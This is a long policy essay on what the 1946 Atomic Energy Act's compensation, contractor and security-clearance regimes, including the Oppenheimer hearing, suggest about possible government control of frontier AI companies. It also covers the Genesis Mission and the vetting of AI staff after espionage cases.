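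A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law punishes theft but, unlike patent law, does not stop a rival who discovers the same thing independently. The weights of a closed model seem to fit the definition well, though few courts have ruled on the question. A company with careless security might not qualify, because it may not have taken reasonable steps to protect them. The weights of an open model are public, so its developer would have no trade secret in them for the government to take.

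The leading case on whether the government must pay for a trade secret is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides for sale, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on them. The agency used such data to assess competitors' products and planned to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that if state law treats a trade secret as property, the Constitution protects it as it protects land. But what Monsanto could claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency could use the data, so a company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell.

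On this reasoning, Congress could get a lot from AI companies without compensating them. It could require a license to sell a frontier model and grant one only to companies that disclose their training methods, or even the model's weights. Section 7 of the 1946 Act similarly required companies that wanted a license for a civilian use to share whatever technical information the AEC thought would help others enter the business.

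This argument has limits. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government wanted raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued, citing *Monsanto*, that nobody had forced them to sell raisins. The Supreme Court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up part of the crop, and that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A frontier model that can help with cyberattacks looks more like the pesticides, and one that drafts letters looks more like the raisins, but the same model may do both.

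### Pricing one company

The government has never had to price a frontier AI company. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation near $2 trillion, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, which cites *The New York Times*. The sale would raise more than $100 billion, or roughly one-twentieth of that valuation, so even a successful offering would not prove that anyone would pay $2 trillion for the whole company. A $2 trillion valuation is a thousand times what Truman said the Manhattan Project had cost, or more than fifty times after adjusting for inflation.

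Suppose Congress took over the entire company and told a new board to use the 1946 factors.

| Factor | Likely effect on the payment |
|---|---|
| Defenses in an infringement suit | Lowers it for methods that are already public, and has little effect on secret weights |
| Federal funding of the research | Lowers it slightly, for techniques that grew out of government grants |
| Usefulness, novelty and importance | Raises it, though less if rivals sell models that are nearly as good |
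| Owner's cost, if the board considers it | Lowers it sharply |
| Actual use | Raises it if the government runs the models widely, and lowers it if officials lock them away |

Basing compensation on cost would make the biggest difference to the amount owed. Epoch AI's quarterly figure for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including what the company needs to serve customers, comes to about $40 billion a year, or 2 percent of its $2 trillion valuation. Even several years of such spending would be a small part of that valuation, because investors are paying for profits they expect later.

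A board could use these factors to justify a low offer, but the owners could then sue. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. Courts normally award what a willing buyer would pay, based on the owner's loss and not on what the government does with the property. A company that had spent little and whose models the government meant to lock away could therefore still win close to its market value. Under section 13, if the company refused an offer of $200 billion, the board would pay it $100 billion at once. If a court later set compensation at $2 trillion, the Treasury would owe another $1.9 trillion.

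Taking only the weights would probably cost the government less than taking the whole business, because the company would keep its staff and customers and could train another model. If the government took the whole business, it would also have to pay for the company's customer relationships. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required compensation for the customers a laundry lost while the Army used its plant. The government could not seize the researchers, who would be free to resign, and a buyer who expected them to leave would offer less for the business.

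The government would also have to decide whether to take on the company's contracts. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. If the government took on these commitments, it would owe roughly $414 billion on top of the purchase price. If it didn't, the old company would have to pay for data centers with no models to run in them. The suppliers might have no claim to compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer whose steel contract became worthless when the government requisitioned the mill's output.

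The owners of an AI company would also be in a stronger position than Fermi was. He had a single patent with a few years left, and could not see the evidence of how the government used it. A listed company could show a court its daily share price, and its thousands of shareholders would have a reason to press for compensation. Common Dreams wants Congress to delay the share offering partly because pension and index funds would soon hold the shares, and their investors would resist attempts to slow the company down.

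## Government-owned laboratories run by contractors

The AEC owned the American atomic industry but ran very little of it. When it took over from the Army in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government employees and about 38,000 contractor employees. Companies and universities operated the reactors, enriched the uranium and designed the bombs in government-owned buildings. People who want the state to control frontier AI, but doubt that civil servants could build it, often point to this arrangement.

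### What the contracts required

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the AEC choose whether to use contractors. Under section 4, the agency could make fissile material itself or pay others to make it in plants the agency owned, and section 3 gave it a similar choice for research. The AEC could also keep the Army's wartime contracts in force, so it did not have to recruit a new workforce in its first months.

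A contractor that produced fissile material had to report on its work, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules, so its staff needed clearances. It could not subcontract any of the work without permission. In return, the AEC could pay in advance, and could pick a contractor without advertising for bids if it certified that national security required this.

Most industrial contractors worked for their costs plus a fixed fee. Suppose the AEC and a company agreed on a fee of $300,000 for work they expected to cost $10 million. If the work cost $12 million, the government paid $12.3 million. A fee set as a percentage of costs would have rewarded the company for inflating them. The fixed fee removed that incentive, but it didn't reward the company for keeping costs down.

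Fees varied a great deal. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission was choosing an operator for a new uranium plant near Cincinnati. Mallinckrodt, a chemical company that had processed uranium during the war, wanted at least $1,350,000 a year. The National Lead Company offered to do it for $100,000 and got the job.

The government took nearly all the financial risk. Neighbors of the Cincinnati plant sued National Lead over radioactive pollution, and in 1989 the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's contracts, paid $78 million to settle.

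### The University of California at Los Alamos

In early 1943 the Army planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos officers. Several of those it wanted to recruit objected that military rank would get in the way of scientific argument. One was the physicist Robert Bacher, who later became one of the first five AEC commissioners. The Army agreed to start with a civilian laboratory and convert it later, but never did. The University of California became the scientists' employer.

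The university hired and paid the staff and bought supplies, and the government reimbursed it. The university took no profit but received an allowance for overhead. It had little say in what the laboratory did, since the director took his instructions on weapons from the Army and later from the AEC. Its name helped mainly with recruiting, because many physicists who disliked the idea of working for the government were happy to work for a university.

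The University of California's regents had expected the job to end with the war, but they renewed the contract. The university ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and has since shared the work with industrial partners. The AEC also hired the university to run a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. The two laboratories competed over bomb designs even though the university ran both.

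### DuPont and General Electric at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont did not want to build plutonium reactors. General Groves asked it to do so in the autumn of 1942, and its engineers spent a week reviewing the research. According to the Department of Energy's short history *DuPont Company*, they found that regular production might start in 1945 if every assumption turned out well, but they thought this was unlikely. The company accepted anyway because Groves told it that no other firm could do the work and that the war might depend on it.

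DuPont built the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, as well as a construction camp for up to 51,000 people. After the First World War, critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for selling explosives, and it feared being called that again. It therefore limited its fee to one dollar and gave the government all patent rights, and the government protected it against losses. DuPont insisted on complete control of the project, which at first angered the Chicago physicists who had invented the process.

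In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find someone to replace it. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company to stay, but it refused. General Electric took over in September 1946, and the government built it a nuclear laboratory at Schenectady, New York, where the company had its headquarters. The laboratory was worth more to General Electric than a fee, because the company hoped for a future in atomic power. In 1951 the AEC extended the contract for both sites to June 1956, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951).

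DuPont returned in 1950, when the AEC asked it to build reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. It agreed on condition that it have full responsibility and a letter from Truman confirming that the project was important. The fee was again one dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company had not wanted the work, partly because the government was suing to break it up in three antitrust cases and might use the company's new size against it. DuPont ran the site until 1989.

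### Union Carbide at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide had run the main enrichment plant since the war, and in 1947 it took over a second plant that had also enriched uranium. The AEC had more trouble finding a contractor for the research laboratory there. Monsanto, another chemical company, stopped running it in 1947, and the AEC chose the University of Chicago to replace it but then switched to Union Carbide.

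The laboratory's scientists were dismayed. According to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, people still generally assumed that only universities and private institutions could provide the right climate for basic research, and Union Carbide's assurances that it would support such research won over few of the scientists (Hewlett and Duncan 1972). Union Carbide was also a private institution, so the scientists probably worried that a manufacturer would treat the laboratory like one of its factories. The company nevertheless stayed until 1984.

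### Western Electric at Sandia

Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as the branch of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into weapons the military could store and drop. By 1948 it was doing so much engineering and production that the University of California no longer wanted to run it.

The AEC turned to the telephone company AT&T, whose research arm, Bell Laboratories, and manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had experience designing complicated equipment and making it reliable. On May 13, 1949, Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had the chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson on May 30. According to Sandia Lab News (2019), Wilson raised the antitrust suit then pending against his company and the amount of defense work it already had, and said he preferred to take no profit or fee.

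Western Electric set up a subsidiary, the Sandia Corporation, which took over the laboratory on November 1, 1949. Some 1,700 university employees moved to its payroll. The government reimbursed all its costs and interfered very little in how it ran the laboratory. According to Furman's *Contracting in the National Interest* (1988), AT&T was still working without profit or fee nearly forty years later.

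AT&T did have something to gain from running Sandia. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied against the separation, arguing that it would disrupt military work, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. Sandia was a small part of that military work, but it was the part that President Truman had personally asked the company to take on.

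### Stockpile growth and the 1949 investigation

In April 1947, during their first year, the commissioners told Truman that the country had hardly any bombs ready for use. Declassified official figures show that the stockpile then grew quickly.

| Year | Weapons in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1951 | 438 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |

The stockpile grew more than 180-fold in eight years. Better bomb designs, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tested in 1948, let it make more weapons from the same supply of plutonium and uranium. By 1950 the existing plants were running at full capacity, according to the AEC's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress*, and making more weapons required new plants. Truman ordered a large expansion after the first Soviet test in August 1949. By 1952 the contractors employed well over 100,000 people, many of them in construction,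 while the AEC had fewer than 7,000 employees.

Money and political urgency explain much of this growth, and government employees might have achieved it too. The contracts clearly offered speed, because the AEC could ask DuPont to build reactors again instead of learning how to build them itself.

Congress examined the AEC's management before most of the expansion. In May 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. He complained of construction overruns at Hanford, high staff turnover, and a bottle of enriched uranium that had gone missing from the Argonne laboratory, which the University of Chicago ran. The laboratory eventually recovered most of the uranium.

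The Joint Committee held weeks of hearings. In October its Democratic majority cleared the AEC, and the Republicans dissented. The charges were mostly about money and paperwork, which outsiders could understand. The committee was much less able to judge whether the AEC was producing enough bombs. McMahon, its chairman, said publicly that year that even he did not know how many the country had.

### Secrecy and the cleanup bill

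The AEC wrote the safety rules for its plants, inspected the plants, and could classify the results. No outside regulator checked its work, and the AEC's duty to promote atomic energy gave it little reason to publicize hazards.

In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in an exercise known as the Green Run, contaminating about 500,000 acres. Residents did not find out until 1986. At Oak Ridge, the weapons plant run by Union Carbide lost about two million pounds of mercury, much of it to a nearby creek and the surrounding soil. Officials classified a 1977 report on the losses and released it only in 1983, after a local newspaper asked for it. The next year a federal court ruled, over the Energy Department's objection, that hazardous waste law applied to the plant.

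For several years the Department of Energy has estimated the future cost of cleaning up its sites at more than $500 billion. In 2025 it put the remaining cost at Hanford alone at between $364 billion and $589 billion. DuPont and General Electric will pay hardly any of this, because the government bore the risk of their work.

Some of the damage came from wartime haste and from ignorance about waste, which private owners might have shared. But they would have faced lawsuits and state inspectors much earlier. The same danger would arise if the government owned a frontier AI laboratory and could classify reports of its accidents, because officials would decide whether the public learned about their own mistakes.

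### The Energy Department's laboratories as a model for AI

The AEC's laboratories now belong to the Energy Department, and universities and companies still run nearly all of them. In a 2024 essay, *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, argued that they offer much of what a national AI effort would need. He pointed to the department's 17 laboratories, its powerful supercomputers, its knowledge of electricity supply, and almost eighty years of practice at keeping secrets.

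He also described how the Idaho National Laboratory helps competing companies develop new reactors. Separate teams of laboratory scientists work with each company, and confidentiality agreements keep one company's designs from the others. A government laboratory could do the same for rival AI developers. This is persuasive, but the arrangement differs from the one at Hanford. The reactor companies own their designs and use the laboratory's services, whereas DuPont ran a government plant and owned nothing in it.

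Poneman thought the comparison with the Manhattan Project broke down quickly, because private companies hold the main AI inventions and make most of the investment. He noted that the department had traditionally developed supercomputers on a six-year cycle, while Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year. Supervision is another weakness. By his count, about 14,000 federal officials oversaw, "at least theoretically", more than 95,000 contractors. The officials often have to rely on contractors for technical advice about the contractors' own work.

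### The Genesis Mission

In the summer of 2024 the Department of Energy proposed FASST, a program to link its laboratories, data and supercomputers for AI research, and Poneman's essay supported it. President Trump took up a similar idea in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission. Hendrix noted the resemblance in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*.

*Executive Order 14363* (2025) calls its mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models for scientific research, and to use it on national problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The order contains no provisions for taking control of frontier models or restricting who may build them.

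For outside partners, the order relies on cooperative research agreements, which the laboratories have used for decades. The Secretary must set standard terms for sharing data and models, and clear policies on trade secrets and the ownership of inventions. Companies can choose whether to become partners, but those that do must meet the government's security and vetting requirements.

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among them. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to cooperate, and the organizations had either expressed interest or already had projects with the laboratories. A consortium followed in February 2026. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five nuclear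 weapons plants and sites, and 41 other organizations, which had promised more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Most of this is not cash. A compute credit lets the recipient use the donor's machines or models, so its dollar value depends on the price the donor would otherwise charge.

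The government's share is less certain. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted commitments from more than 15 agencies. But FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that, as of November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for the year. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for work related to the mission. The Senate amount is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it was "limited by funding".

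The mission had started 297 research projects by then. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them.

| | DuPont at Hanford, 1942–1946 | AI companies in the Genesis Mission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | The government owned the plant | The companies keep their own data centers and models, and the laboratories keep theirs |
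| Money | The government paid every cost and a fee of one dollar | The companies contribute credits and tools, and the government funds research teams |
| Inventions | All patent rights went to the government | Teams typically keep their inventions, and the government may use them |
| Other customers | None | Businesses and the public |

During the war, the government supplied the plant and hired a company's skill, whereas companies now supply much of the equipment the laboratories use. Describing this approach at a trade show in 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department wanted to "make a business deal that works for industry and government", according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The AEC could set stricter terms because it owned everything the contractor worked with.

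### One customer or millions

DuPont could give up its patents and its profit because plutonium was not its business. It made nylon, paint and explosives before the war and went back to them afterwards. It also had no one else to sell plutonium to, so it never had to choose between the government and another customer.

An AI company would have to make that choice constantly, because it earns its money by selling access to the same models the government would want to own. On DuPont's terms, it would have to hand over its main product and be reimbursed only for its costs. Even a company that wanted to help its country would struggle to justify this to its investors, and the government would probably have to buy the models first.

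A company could instead put its government work in a separate unit. DuPont kept the plutonium project in its own division, and Western Electric created the Sandia Corporation. An AI company could run a government-owned model in a government data center with cleared staff while it kept selling its ordinary models elsewhere. But a plutonium engineer who went back to making nylon had little use for what he had learned at Hanford, and he could not have made plutonium without a reactor. An AI engineer could use a training method from the government laboratory in the company's commercial models the next day. Unless the contract forbade that, the government would be paying for a laboratory whose results soon reached the market. But such a ban would make it hard for the company to persuade its best people to join.

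Indemnity would also be more dangerous for AI than it was at Hanford. The government promised to cover any harm from Hanford because no sensible company would have taken the job otherwise, and most of that harm stayed near the plant. An operator with the same promise for a frontier model could cause damage far from its data center, and would have less reason to prevent it than an operator that was liable.

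The contractor model fits better where the government is the only customer, as in weapons design. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. Tests that compare a model's answers with nuclear secrets also need secure buildings and cleared staff, which the laboratories already have. For such work the department could pay a company to run a model on government machines, under an arrangement much like the AEC's in 1947. The department could inspect the model and would own the results, but it would still not control the versions that the company sold to everyone else.

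## Security clearances and the Oppenheimer hearing

Under section 10 of the 1946 Act, the AEC could sign a production contract only with a company that promised in writing to keep employees away from Restricted Data until they were cleared. For each employee, the FBI had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC then had to determine that giving the person access would not endanger the country's security. License holders and universities with research agreements made the same promise. The AEC could not hire its own staff without an FBI report, except in an emergency.

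### The Q clearance

The AEC called permission to see Restricted Data a Q clearance. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators* (2014), Colonel Charles Banks, an intelligence officer under General Groves, proposed a standard form that asked every applicant about loyalty and personal history. It became the Personnel Security Questionnaire, which is probably where the Q comes from. One contractor's applicants also gave their fingerprints and received an extract from the 1946 Act.

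The number of investigations was a problem from the start. Under the Act, the roughly 42,000 people the AEC inherited could keep any wartime access only until the FBI had investigated them, and the expansion of the early 1950s added tens of thousands more. Many of them, such as construction workers, never saw Restricted Data, but high turnover meant there were always new people to investigate. In April 1952 Congress gave most investigations of contractors' staff to the Civil Service Commission and left the FBI with the AEC's own employees and the most sensitive jobs. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 165* (1953) required the Civil Service Commission to send a case back to the FBI if it found anything that cast doubt on the person's loyalty.

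The clearance system has outlasted the AEC. Title 42 of the U.S. Code still requires a report on "character, associations, and loyalty". According to *How many people have Q Clearance?* (Wellerstein, 2021), the Energy Department issues Q clearances under the same requirements as Top Secret clearances and repeats the investigation every five years.

### One employer for a whole field

A reactor engineer whom the AEC refused to clear could not go to a competitor, as an engineer rejected by General Motors could go to Ford. The AEC owned all the production plants, and every contractor had agreed to the same clearance rule. The ban on producing fissile material abroad also ruled out work at foreign plants. She could teach physics or work in one of the fields that the AEC had released in 1948, but she could not lawfully work as a reactor engineer.

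The Act gave workers little protection against dismissal. Section 12 required the AEC to provide an administrative review before it dismissed one of its own employees, but it did not mention contractors' employees, who were about nine-tenths of the workforce. The AEC extended a review procedure to them through its own rules, which it could change.

The standard for clearance became stricter in April 1953, when President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10450. Under Truman's program, the test for federal employees had been whether there was reasonable doubt about their loyalty. Under Eisenhower's order, employing a person had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and heavy drinking, unreliability and what the order called "sexual perversion" counted against them. Loyal employees could now be considered security risks, and any doubt was resolved against them.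 The order also required agencies to review employees they had already investigated in depth and approved.

### Borden's letter and the charges

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee from 1947 to 1952 and then stayed on as a consultant. As a professor at Berkeley before the war, he had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been party members. The AEC reviewed his FBI file in 1947 and let him keep his access.

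William Borden, who had directed the Joint Committee's staff, thought this was a mistake. The National Park Service's *People of the AEC* describes him as an advocate of a larger stockpile and the hydrogen bomb who left the committee by May 1953 after an incident with secret documents. He had spent a long time studying Oppenheimer's security file. In *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer* (1953), he listed the secrets Oppenheimer could see, from war plans to the details of hydrogen weapons, and gave his opinion that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent.

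The letter contained little new evidence. According to the *Notes for Chapter Sixteen* of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, one source of Borden's suspicion was a statement by the spy Klaus Fuchs that the Soviets had an agent at Berkeley by 1942. A member of the Joint Committee's staff who assessed the letter that December disputed many of its points. But Hoover had sent the letter to the White House, and on December 3 Eisenhower ordered officials to put a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information.

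Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and Kenneth Nichols, its general manager, told Oppenheimer on December 21 that he could resign or face a hearing. He refused to resign. Two days later, Nichols suspended his clearance in a letter listing about two dozen charges, nearly all about old associations. The letter, which Famous Trials' *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) reproduces, mentions money he had given through a Communist official and a 1941 house-warming party that raised funds for a Communist newspaper.

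The last charge instead concerned the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee had advised against a crash program to build it, but Truman ordered work on it the following January. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had gone on opposing the project and had discouraged other scientists from joining it. Oppenheimer (1954) noted in *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* that he had to meet the tests in both the 1946 Act and Eisenhower's order.

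### Three weeks in April 1954

The AEC appointed a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954.

The AEC called the hearing an inquiry, but it ran much like a trial in which only one side knew the evidence. The board spent the week before it reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, and did not let Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. Robb had a clearance, but Garrison had at first decided not to seek one. He applied shortly before the hearing, and the AEC did not grant it in time, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's home and office telephones since January and gave Strauss reports of his conversations with his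 lawyers. Oppenheimer had also not seen some of the documents Robb used to question him, including the transcript of an interview that security officers had secretly recorded in 1943.

Oppenheimer's August 1943 interview with security officers did him the most damage. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints his account of a brief conversation the previous winter, when Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer said he had called it a terrible thing to do. But he told security officers nothing until that interview, when he invented a version in which the go-between had approached three people. He did not name Chevalier until Groves ordered him to that December. Under Robb's questioning, he admitted that he had lied.

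Borden also appeared, but Garrison's team declined to cross-examine him, arguing that he had offered conclusions and not evidence. Time reported that Gray agreed the board had no evidence of espionage. David Griggs, a geophysicist who had advised the Air Force, testified that Oppenheimer was the only scientist he knew whose loyalty he seriously doubted. Most of the prominent scientists who testified took Oppenheimer's side. The physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that if the AEC didn't want his advice, "you don't consult him, period".

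The reasons for the decision changed as the case moved upward.

| Stage | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols's letter, December 23, 1953 | Suspension | Communist associations, the Chevalier affair and opposition to the hydrogen bomb |
| Hearing board, May 27, 1954 | 2–1 against restoring the clearance | Disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb and lack of candor |
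| Nichols's recommendation, June 12 | Against | Mainly his falsehoods to security officers |
| The commissioners, June 29 | 4–1 against | Defects of character and continuing associations, with no weight given to his hydrogen-bomb opinions |

The board's majority found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but still voted against restoring his clearance. Evans, the only scientist on the board, objected that the AEC had cleared him in 1947 on largely the same facts. In the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) decision, Commissioner Joseph Campbell traced the case back to Borden's letter, and Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer Nichols's recommendation. His clearance would have expired with his consulting contract on June 30, one day after the commission's vote.

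Oppenheimer never held a clearance again and died in 1967. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not hold a new hearing on whether he should have had a clearance.

### Whether the officials had a case

The Chevalier affair would trouble any security officer. Oppenheimer, the head of the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, had learned of a route for passing information to the Soviet Union, waited months to report it, and then lied to investigators. He remained friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953. Fuchs had shown that a spy could work at Los Alamos undetected. The legal test was future risk, so officials did not have to prove that Oppenheimer had betrayed anything. Groves, who had overruled his own security officers to clear Oppenheimer in 1943, testified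 that he would not clear him under the Act then in force.

They could also answer Rabi that Oppenheimer advised the Defense Department and other agencies as well as the AEC. Letting his AEC contract lapse would have left those agencies to decide whether to keep consulting a man the FBI had just reported to the President.

The AEC had known most of this in 1947, which weakens the case. The main new facts concerned Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, which his post had required him to give. The commissioners said that they had ignored his opinions, but the charge had stood against him for six months, and two members of the board had counted his conduct on the subject against him. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse the procedure either. The AEC could have cleared Garrison as quickly as it cleared Robb, and listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers protected no atomic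 secrets. Historians who later worked from notes on Soviet intelligence files found that Soviet officers had tried to recruit Oppenheimer and failed, so Borden's central accusation was almost certainly wrong.

Scientists took the decision as a warning. The Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the lobbying against the May-Johnson bill, sent Strauss two statements in July 1954 on how to protect the rights of government employees and applicants. The AEC had told witnesses that their testimony would be confidential but published the transcript in June, which gave future witnesses reason to hesitate before speaking candidly about a colleague.

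### Thefts and proposals to vet AI staff

No law requires a clearance to work on a frontier AI model unless the work involves government secrets. Much of the pressure for vetting comes from cases of theft. In March 2024, the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024). The indictment dated the thefts to 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post. A jury convicted him in early 2026, according to a senator's page on the U.S. Senate (2026) website.

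In the second, less clear case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to court papers described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that prosecutors charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, which also reports that AI companies are hiring former intelligence officers, mostly at salaries of $200,000 to $500,000.

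Two convictions or charges in a workforce of many thousands are weak evidence of how common theft is, partly because companies may not notice it. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that in April 2026 senators wrote to the heads of nine companies asking how they vetted employees, how many Chinese nationals they employed, and how many of those could reach model weights. Answers to the last two questions would not have identified a Saudi engineer, so the cases do show that the senators' main concern, Chinese staff, is too narrow.

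The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. Companies lose nothing under that clause if they decline, but in 1947 a company that refused to make the promise required by section 10 got no contract.

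A week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took a harder line by banning the export of two Anthropic models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that when Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, its foreign employees lost access too. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity executives had asked the administration to lift the ban, which they thought could help America's adversaries. The department withdrew it on June 30. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea after companies objected.

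### Recruitment

According to Just Security, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. A citizens-only rule would exclude fewer researchers than these figures suggest, because many foreign-born researchers have become Americans, but the loss would still be large. The companies do not publish how many of their foreign-born researchers are not citizens.

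The 1946 Act did not limit clearances to citizens, although later executive orders on classified information generally do. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942, and a citizens-only rule would have kept him out. A clearance system can also push people towards a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, lost his military clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The US government held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program. An AI researcher would find the move easier, since strong developers abroad are hiring. For this reason, the Quincy Institute argues that excluding people by nationality harms the country that does it, and favors targeted safeguards in sensitive fields.

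Just Security proposes to match the vetting to the job. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about travel, business and regular contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a government investigation, with continuing checks. This suits AI much better than requiring a Q clearance for everyone, because a company can restrict the weights to a small team while hundreds of people work on other parts of the model.

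It would still leave some people out. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to her country. Each license application covers one person, who cannot do the controlled work until officials decide. For technology on the stricter list of military items, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

Vetting also raises the problem of secret evidence. In California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, an employer that orders an investigative report on someone must disclose what it covers, get the person's consent and offer a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the candidate should not see such an assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect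 sources, but an engineer could lose her job because of a file that neither she nor her employer had read. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison, faced much the same difficulty in 1954, although he knew the charges.

### Critics inside the companies

AI employees have criticized their companies openly in 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Some complaints at OpenAI were that the company kept too little secret. Five people told NDTV that staff had warned for years that anyone with access to the company's code could read the details of many projects. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting itself.

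City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* had described a stricter OpenAI in July 2025, with fingerprint scans and projects open only to approved staff. Both accounts could be true if the rules covered only the most sensitive work. The restrictions slowed collaboration, frustrated some teams and raised worries about suspicion of Asian employees, even though OpenAI could relax them at any time.

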